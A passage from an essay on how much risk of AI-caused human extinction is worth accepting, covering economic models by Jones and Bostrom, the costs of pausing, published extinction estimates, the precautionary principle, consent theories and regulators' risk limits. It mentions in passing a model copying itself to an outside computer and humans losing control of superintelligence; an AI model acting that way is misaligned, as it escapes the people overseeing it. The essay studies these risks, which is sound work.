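At the start, a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption (*v* = 6), so a 1 per cent chance each year that the AI kills everyone means an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the chance were 2 per cent each year, the expected loss would be 12 per cent from the start, and they should never begin.

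How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called *risk aversion*. When it is 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. At 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and at 3, an eighth.

With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI in Jones's model for 40 years. They would become 55 times as rich if they survived, but would face a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. Jones says that he "completely made up" the annual risks and chose them only to show how the trade-off works.

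### A worked example

A simpler case makes it easier to see why the answer moves so much. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or makes everyone ten times as rich for good. Count death as zero and a year of life at today's consumption as *v*. If the AI succeeds, a year is worth *v* plus a gain. The gamble beats staying put if

(1 − p) × (v + gain) > v

so the highest acceptable chance of extinction is

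gain / (v + gain)

With logarithmic utility, a tenfold increase in consumption raises utility by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. For risk aversion γ above 1, the gain is (1 − 10^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1).

| Risk aversion | Gain | Highest acceptable chance if v = 6 | If v = 4.5 | If v = 6 and consumption becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 28% | 34% | anything short of certainty |
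| 2 | 0.90 | 13% | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.495 | 8% | 10% | 8% |

The lower value of *v* comes from figures in Jones's later paper, which values the rest of an average American's life at about 180 years of consumption. Dividing that by 40 remaining years gives 4.5. Using the lower value changes the results by a few points, much less than changing risk aversion does.

The last column shows why. With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in wealth adds 2.3, so wealth can improve life without limit. With risk aversion of 2, the total gain can never exceed 1, and people who are ten times richer already have 90 per cent of it, so they would risk very little for the rest. This disagreement is about how much wealth improves people's lives, and knowing more about AI would not resolve it.

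With logarithmic utility, Jones calculates that a one-in-three risk would be acceptable. He finds this result unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1. A higher coefficient brings the acceptable risk well below one in three, though it remains much higher than anyone would tolerate from an aircraft.

### What longer lives add

In a second model, Jones makes the risk a one-off and lets AI improve medicine. Without AI, people in this model live for 100 years on average and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. He then works out the highest risk that would still be worth taking.

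| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 per cent risk, half the figure in the simpler example, because people would have become much richer without AI. Doubling the length of life raises the figure to about 30 per cent. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra wealth does, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both affect how long people live.

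The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive is going to die of something. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as

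(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, which lowers the limit to about 44 per cent. The second is that a superintelligence that spares humanity will certainly cure ageing. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that it does, and people otherwise live as long as they do now, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. Bostrom could rightly reply that this leaves out other ways life might improve, but most of the 97 per cent came from assuming that people would live 1,400 years.

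He also recognises that people don't value life in proportion to its length, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he allows for mild risk aversion, the best launch date becomes somewhat later. Someone who could value no life, however long, at more than twice an ordinary one should refuse any risk of death above 50 per cent.

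No single limit would suit everybody. Jones observes that poor people have more to gain from growth, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less time to wait. By Bostrom's reasoning, Olle Häggström, who is 58, should be more impatient than a younger man, but in *full speed ahead* he finds the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Waiting, and the cost of delay

All the limits so far come from comparing building a dangerous AI now with never building it. A risk can be acceptable in that comparison and still be a mistake to take now, because people might do better by waiting.

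In the example with tenfold consumption and risk aversion of 2, the limit on acceptable risk is 13 per cent. We now assume that the risk today is 10 per cent and that ten years of safety research would halve it. We also discount the future by 2 per cent a year, to allow for impatience and for the people who die in the meantime. On a scale where never building the AI is worth 6, building it now is worth 6.2 and building it in ten years is worth 6.5.

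Jones acknowledges leaving this option out. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include it, along with growth from sources other than AI, and both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Such results can be fragile. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of recommended pauses, and the corrected table includes a pause in some cases where the original did not.

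Bostrom works out the best time to launch by balancing the fall in risk against the deaths that occur during the wait. People should launch when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m₀* is the yearly chance of dying now, *m₁* is the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the wait is about nine years. Very slow safety research also favours an early launch, since there is little point in waiting for progress that isn't coming.

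But Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying at 1 in 40, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 1 in 130 people. Because the risk of dying rises with age, 1 in 40 may be a fair average over a lifetime, but the current rate matters more for a choice about the next few years. At that rate, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. Bostrom's formula therefore supports haste much less than his examples suggest.

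In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A year's delay could lead to at most 62 million deaths, and only if AI would have prevented every death on Earth that year. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 82 million lives. So a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, say from 10 to 9 per cent. Andreessen's claim holds if the risk is close to zero or if delay does nothing to reduce it.

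A slowdown also needn't apply to all AI. The magazine Prospect argues that AI's real successes have come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win a Nobel prize. A government could limit the most capable general models and leave specialised medical systems alone. This would not satisfy people who expect cures to come mainly from general models that do research.

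Some pauses could increase the danger. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, and that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. He prefers to move quickly until a superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers could learn the most from testing the real system. A company would then need to be able to stop when it had the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom admits that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

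### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper considers only people already alive. In the version he posted on a forum, he stresses that it leaves out other important factors. The largest is the people who might live later, and counting them would strongly favour caution. The comparison with a dying patient suits each individual much better than it suits the species, because humanity, unlike each person now alive, doesn't have to die.

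If humanity could last for a billion years, a ten-year delay would take up one hundred-millionth of that time. Someone who counts all those years equally should accept the delay even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100 million. Jones gets a similar result when he gives future people more weight. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero.

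Jones gets the opposite result when AI does lengthen lives. With a low enough discount rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because the many people born in the future also live longer. This is partly because the model's population grows faster when fewer people die. In another of his examples, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the acceptable risk is 50 per cent. These calculations assume that people couldn't get longer lives some other way. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans in a few centuries, a society that cared equally about all future people would have no reason to risk extinction to get there sooner.

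In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base their policy on future generations at all. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Taken to its conclusion, it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, a policy democratic governments couldn't adopt. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

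### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches the same conclusion with numbers. Here he assumes that companies will build the AI regardless and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

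How much people should spend on reducing a risk differs from how much they would pay to remove it, because some of the spending would be wasted. Jones assumes in his main case that the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, that safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. He finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. His calculation counts only the selfish interests of people now alive.

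Because his inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or the money did too little good. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper, called the uncertainty about its inputs huge but thought a lack of data was no reason to abandon an important problem.

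The weakest assumption in Jones's model may be that spending more on safety research makes AI safer. He can choose a plausible number for this effect, but nobody has shown that doubling the budget would lower the chance of extinction by any particular amount. If researchers don't yet know how to control a superintelligence, a government might do more good by delaying its development than by funding a larger research programme, and the model doesn't compare the two.

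### Rules that refuse the trade

Some people think it is a mistake to weigh benefits against ruin at all. The best-known alternative is the *precautionary principle*. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, this version still allows trade-offs. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

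*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and several colleagues, defends a strong version of the principle, but only for harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They argue that repeated risks accumulate. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet will eventually lose it all if every bet carries a fixed chance of loss, however small. High average winnings don't help, because a gambler who has lost everything can't keep betting. A society could likewise ruin itself through a series of bets that each looked worthwhile. AI companies release new models every few months, so their risks may resemble such a series more than a single operation on a dying patient.

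The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a government demands years of tests before it approves a drug, it protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die while they wait. In his view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they look at one of the two dangers. He still supported special precautions where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, as long as people also consider the precautions' costs and the new risks they create.

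Sunstein's objection is strong against a ban on all AI, which would let some patients die for lack of a treatment. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to extinction risks. Millions of people can die because medical progress is slower, but the survivors could still make that progress later. To use Sunstein's argument against such a rule, a defender of AI has to identify a danger of restricting AI that is also irreversible, such as a nuclear war that a superintelligence would have prevented or a permanent tyranny set up to enforce the ban.

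Taleb's rule needs a limit too, because almost anything could conceivably cause ruin. His group applied it to genetically modified crops, which farmers have grown on a huge scale since the 1990s without any such disaster. Someone has to decide which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, as the physicists did when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome makes sense under three conditions: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. AI arguably meets the first and last conditions. Whether it meets the second depends, like Jones's results, on how risk-averse people are and what they stand to gain. Someone who is highly risk-averse doesn't need to be ten times richer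 and loses little by giving up the gamble, but a patient with a fatal disease may care about the gains more than anything else.

### How likely is extinction?

Using these limits requires a probability, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, started a public argument with the estimate that Altman later complained about. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that he puts the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

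Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at about 50 per cent, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language summary of an Express story. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told an audience in India that there was a one in three chance of this within ten years, adding, "It depends on what we do next," according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several other estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The lowest estimate here comes from a 2023 study of 89 experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction, reported in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

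| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | Mostly because of what people do in the next few years to a decade |
| Alex Turner | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity | Within ten years |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | No date given |
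| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| AI researchers in the survey | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Existential catastrophe | No date given |
| Superforecasters and other experts | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |

These people aren't all estimating the same thing. Things could go very badly without humanity going extinct, and a 10 per cent chance within a decade is far more alarming than the same chance within a century. Many of the estimates also combine a guess about how dangerous the technology is with a guess about how people will respond to it. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, separates the two by saying he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment. A conditional forecast like this is more useful to a government, because it can influence whether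 the condition is met.

Irving has explained that he thought the chance was somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent and that he couldn't be more precise, so he took the midpoint, 50 per cent. That is an honest way to report uncertainty, but the result depends on which kind of average he uses. The geometric mean would have been 30 per cent. Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner for his work on AI, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

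Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws the stronger conclusion that we can't learn much about the world from the estimates. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, influenced by what people want, and she thinks the estimates vary so widely because people are clueless. She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

The numbers are hard to test. If humanity survives the next ten years, that will hardly count against Hubinger's estimate, because he already thinks survival is more likely than not. Suppose somebody thinks the chance of extinction in that period is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.4 per cent. After ten safe years, they should still give the 10 per cent view a probability of about 47 per cent. Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions, such as when a model will first copy itself to an outside computer, but a good record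 on those doesn't prove that they are right about extinction.

Being clueless doesn't make the risk zero, however. A person who gives equal weight to estimates of 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent should act as if the chance were about 10 per cent, because a cost-benefit calculation uses the average. To justify ignoring the risk, they would need a reason to be confident in the low estimate. NASA's managers had that confidence about the space shuttle. As Price recounts, they told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

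Other critics object more to how AI risk is discussed than to the numbers. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in Prospect that if governments build regulations around "a future fantasy", they will give up on governing the technology that already exists. The linguist Emily Bender complains that reporters treat people in the industry as the only experts. They may be right about where the attention goes, but a government can regulate present harms and extinction risks at the same time, and some rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would help with both.

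Another worry is that the size of the harm dominates the calculation. If extinction would mean the loss of a billion billion future lives, then even a one in a billion chance of causing it is an expected loss of a billion lives. That outweighs almost any benefit, so anyone could win the argument by inventing a bad enough outcome. This is a good objection to calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. It doesn't apply to Jones's spending paper, which counts only people now alive and starts from a risk of 1 per cent. Huge benefits can also distort the calculation. Bostrom accepts a 97 per cent chance of death when the benefit is a 1,400-year life, and with logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

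With moderate inputs, some of the disputed probabilities are above the acceptable limits and others are below them. In the example with tenfold consumption, Hubinger's estimate is too high for somebody with risk aversion of 3 but may be acceptable to somebody with risk aversion of 2. With logarithmic utility, it would be well below the limit unless he means much more than 10 per cent. In all three cases, Irving's 50 per cent is too high and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is low enough. The superforecasters' estimate would also weaken Jones's case for heavy spending, at least for now. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, it comes to about 0.05 per cent per decade, and Jones finds that even 0.1 per cent would be too small to justify any spending in his main case.

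## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

A gamble can be good on average without anyone having the right to take it for other people. A surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling man, even if the recipient would gain more years of life than the man would lose. AI companies haven't asked most of the people their products put at risk, so they may not have the right to impose that risk even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms.

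### Chosen and unchosen risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used records of deaths and spending to estimate how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error. His paper "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, illustrate the difference by contrasting skiing with food preservatives, which people mostly don't choose. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would take eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

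The figure of 1,000 is still famous, but it came from very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's numbers and found that his line for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he had put that point in an arbitrary place. When Otway and Cohen left it out, acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit (*B*) for involuntary activities, but only with the 1.8 power for voluntary ones. The ratio between them then depends on the benefit:

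voluntary risk / involuntary risk ∝ B^1.8 / B^6 = B^−4.2

Doubling the benefit would make the ratio about 18 times smaller, so it has no single value. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect what people accept. Motor vehicles also seem out of place on the involuntary line, though many people have no other way to get to work.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected to Starr's method because people put up with many risks that they don't find acceptable. A family may live beside a polluting factory because they can't afford to move. In 1978 the researchers asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high. Slovic and colleagues report that later studies found the same thing, and that whether people accept a risk also depends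 on how familiar it is, how fairly it is distributed and whether it could kill many people at once.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. They asked whether each activity could be riskier, was acceptable or was too risky. Anyone who answered "too risky" completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". People's ranking of the risks had hardly changed since the 1970s, but a lack of choice or control now contributed more to their dread of a risk. The sample was small, and participants earned $3 for about 90 minutes' work, so the study is better evidence of a pattern than of what Americans in general think.

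The dispute between Starr and Fischhoff is relevant to AI because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a follower of Starr might say that they have thereby accepted the risks. Altman doesn't go that far. AP's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (2026) reports that he told reporters in Washington that people can like using AI "and also have anxiety about what it's going to do". Using a chatbot may show that somebody accepts the risk of a wrong answer, but it can't show that they accept a risk of extinction, because they would face that risk even if they closed their account.

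### What could justify imposing a risk

A right never to be put at risk by others would forbid almost everything, including driving. Philosophers who refuse to judge risks simply by adding up expected harms and benefits therefore need another way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. He allows an exception if the risk belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive. People can exchange different kinds of risk too, so somebody who never drives may still gain from ambulances and deliveries. Because the system must benefit each person exposed, large gains for one group can't make up for another group's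 losses.

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposes a similar test, that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks "for every member of society". He was arguing against a common principle in economics, under which a project is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. Fischhoff thinks people who expect to get "the short end of the stick" are right to want compensation every time. He acknowledges that a strict version of his test would let one unlucky person veto anything, and that nobody could interview everyone about every technology, so he offers the test as a starting point for politics. A technology that failed it would need a special justification.

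*Contractualists* ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He compares objections one at a time without adding them up, so a million people's mild annoyance can't outweigh one person's agony. The timing of objections matters a great deal for risks. On an *ex ante* view, people judge the risk before anyone knows who will be hurt, while on an *ex post* view they consider how people will end up.

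Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) has an example in which the ex ante and ex post views favour different choices. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Every parent would probably choose the second vaccine, so the ex ante view favours it. But about 1,000 children will die, and each of them has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours the first. Frick defends the ex ante view. That view fits medicine well, but it can make a loss that is certain to occur look harmless by dividing it into a million small chances.

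In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He considered letting people take such risks as long as they compensated anyone they harmed. One difficulty he saw is that people would fear being attacked even if they knew they would be paid afterwards, and paying the victims does nothing for those who were frightened but never hurt.

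### A scam victim and a displaced worker

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice with AI and persuades her father, who has never used a chatbot, to send £8,000. On Hansson's test, it matters whether the father benefits from AI, for example through better fraud detection at his bank, and whether the companies that profit help pay for the losses. On the ex ante view, he might have agreed to a small risk of fraud in return for these benefits. On the ex post view, we compare his loss with what someone else would lose under a ban. If the same software gives a voice to a person who can't speak, that person's objection to a ban may be stronger than the father's objection to the software. The father could still reasonably complain if the software's makers had ignored a cheap way to stop the fraud.

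Compensation works fairly well for scams. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The banks pay for this, not the companies whose software fraudsters use to clone voices. Altman's willingness to accept some scams is easiest to defend where victims get their money back.

Nozick's theory gives a translator who loses her job to AI very little ground for complaint, because a competitor who takes her customers hasn't violated her rights. The ex ante view helps her only if it assesses her risk as a translator. The average worker's chance of losing a job might look small, but she could see years beforehand that translation was one of the exposed occupations. The ex post view compares her lost career with what the people who gain from cheap translation would lose without it. Some of them, such as a patient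 who needs it to understand his doctor, would lose a lot, but most would lose only a little money. Hansson and Fischhoff would ask what she gets in return for bearing the risk.

One proposed answer is to give the public a share of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own 50 per cent of firms such as OpenAI. AP reports that Altman asked to meet him in June 2026 and told him he supported public ownership of some of the equity, but not half. President Trump has also spoken favourably of a partnership with the public. A public fund would spread the gains, but it wouldn't necessarily compensate the losers. If it paid every American $2,000 a year, a translator who had lost a $50,000 salary would still be $48,000 worse off, while her employed neighbour would be $2,000 better off. She would need targeted support, such as wage insurance or a pension.

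### A small chance of everyone's death

Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after extinction, so payment would have to come first, like the extra wages people earn for dangerous work. At the American regulators' value of $10 million per life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would require a payment of $10,000 to each person. For 8.2 billion people that comes to $82 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Using a lower value for people in poor countries would reduce the total, but it would also mean paying them less for the same risk of death. Some people would refuse any amount, and an AI company couldn't exempt them from the risk of extinction the way an employer can hire somebody else for a dangerous job.

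Everyone faces the risk of extinction equally, but some people would benefit more from AI than others. A patient with a fatal disease, for example, has much more to gain from a cure than a healthy child. The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, suggests that the hope of living indefinitely could make the gamble attractive to the heads of AI companies, though he thinks most of them do care about everyone else. Even if they do, they can't take the risk only for themselves, as a patient choosing risky surgery can.

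Contractualism has trouble with extinction risk. Widespread voice cloning is certain to produce victims, so the ex post objection to it has its full force, but a 1 per cent chance of extinction will probably produce none. If contractualists reduce the objection to match the probability, each person is left with an objection to a 1 per cent chance of death, and because contractualists don't add objections together, 8.2 billion of them weigh no more than one, which can't be right. A contractualist could reply that each person would also lose their children and everything they worked for. This makes each objection stronger, but it still doesn't count how many people have it.

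Nozick thought people could forbid someone to play Russian roulette with an unwilling victim, and owe the player nothing for stopping him. Someone who wants to build a dangerous AI could reply that the victim of Russian roulette gains nothing, while the people an AI endangers might also benefit from it. But benefiting people isn't the same as getting their consent, which Nozick's theory usually requires when nobody can make up for the harm.

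### Limits that regulators use

Regulators can't get the consent of everyone who lives near a chemical plant, so they limit the risk to each person instead. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for a member of the public in nearly all circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Fischhoff notes that HSE uses "tolerable" for risks that people accept until a better trade-off is available.

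In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. For people living near a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their existing risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their existing risk of dying from cancer. Other American rules use a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, which Econlib traces to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was practically zero. According to the same page, an average person has about a 1 in a million chance of dying in any given hour.

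| Limit or goal | Who faces the risk | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, upper limit | The public | 1 in 10,000 |
| US nuclear goal, cancer | People within 10 miles of a plant | About 1 in 500,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | Workers and the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US nuclear goal, accidents | People within a mile of a plant | About 1 in 2,000,000 |
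| 1 in a million over 70 years | Someone living at a plant's boundary | About 1 in 70,000,000 |

HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public, partly because workers have some choice and get paid. That ratio is far below Starr's 1,000. The limits also differ by a factor of thousands, and Fischhoff thinks no single number could be right, because an acceptable risk depends on what people get for it. A worker who lives by the plant gate has accepted the risk in exchange for cheap rent and a short commute, unlike a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived.

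HSE's limits were designed for chemical plants, not for a risk to everybody at once, so a risk below the upper limit doesn't show that AI is acceptable. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half of HSE's upper limit for the public and 50 times its broadly acceptable level. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade comes to over 1 in 100 a year, which would be unacceptable even for a chemical plant because it is at least 100 times the upper limit.

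A limit on individual risk protects the people most exposed to a hazard, who are usually few. If 500 people live close enough to a plant to face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, it will kill one of them about every 20 years. If all 8.2 billion people faced that risk separately, about 820,000 would die each year. If they faced it together, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone died, and otherwise nobody would. Each person's chance of death is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or neither.

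HSE has a separate test for large accidents. It suggests that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site should be less than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths would be 1 in 820 billion a year, and nobody could ever show that a technology met it. HSE's figure is for one industrial site, not for a technology that might also cure diseases around the world, so this extrapolation shows little except that AI needs its own limit on acceptable risk.

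Some analysts give large accidents extra weight by setting the social cost of *N* deaths in one accident at N^α, with α above 1. If α is 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could work, because people also learn from an accident about what may happen next. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths but changed the whole nuclear industry. The formula would likewise set the social cost of the attack on Hugging Face at zero, although people learned a good deal about AI agents from it. The formula also assumes that some people survive to bear the social cost.

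### Who gets to decide

Many people responded to Altman's remarks about accepting "bad things" with insults, but some also made arguments. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, said that Altman shouldn't be deciding for humanity which bad things it has to accept, according to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. Proton, which sells private email, wrote that Altman was happy to accept bad things "as long as they happen to you". The pollster Adam Carlson objected that Altman hadn't said exactly what he meant, which matters because people can't agree to a risk that nobody has described to them.

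Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* reports that Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI and asked whether the bad things included the loss of tens of millions of jobs, mass surveillance, a financial crisis or "mass extinction". The last item was unfair to Altman, who had ruled out catastrophic risk in the same interview, but he could sincerely reject that outcome and still impose a chance of it on others. According to Smith, Altman once put the chance of extinction from AI at about 2 per cent, and later called it "big enough to take seriously". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that in 2023 he also signed a statement that made reducing this risk a global priority.

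Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he and OpenAI's board have the final say on the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, and that "the person you should hold accountable is me" (Fortune, 2025). But holding him accountable is difficult. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Customers can put pressure on him by taking their business elsewhere, but people who never used his products can't.

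His objection to one laboratory controlling AI is also an answer to these critics, because restriction imposes a decision on people too. If a company or government keeps a powerful model from the public, a patient who might have used it to question a diagnosis hasn't agreed to that decision. He is right that restriction isn't neutral, and his critics should explain who would control the restricted models.

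Nozick thought that if the public forbids a man with epilepsy to drive for everyone else's safety, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary part of life. By the same reasoning, a government that restricts the strongest AI models might owe something to the people who lose access to them, such as cheap access to weaker models or to specialised medical ones.

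The two kinds of imposition still differ, because a legislature can lift a mistaken restriction but nobody can reverse an extinction. Altman would also leave the choice to people who use AI, though some of the danger falls on people who don't. His argument is strongest when a user wants to risk her own money on a chatbot's advice, and weakest when a model could help its user attack a hospital.

Developers also argue that if they don't build a superintelligence, somebody less careful will. Smith thinks this defence matters more to them than the hope of immortality. If it is true, a careful company that stays in the race may lower the risk to everyone. But that is a reason to build AI while nobody else will stop, and it doesn't justify opposing a rule that would make all developers stop. Amodei, at least, accepts this and has asked for regulation. He says his company tries to write proposals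 that slow down frontier developers and favour their smaller competitors, according to Reporter.gr.

Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, said that no country and no company should define the future of AI alone. But even a vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent, because voters can impose risks on a minority, and Americans can't vote on behalf of Kenyans. An elected government still has a better claim than a company to decide which ordinary risks, such as scams or lost jobs, are acceptable, because people who dislike the result can campaign to change it.

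### What the public says it would accept

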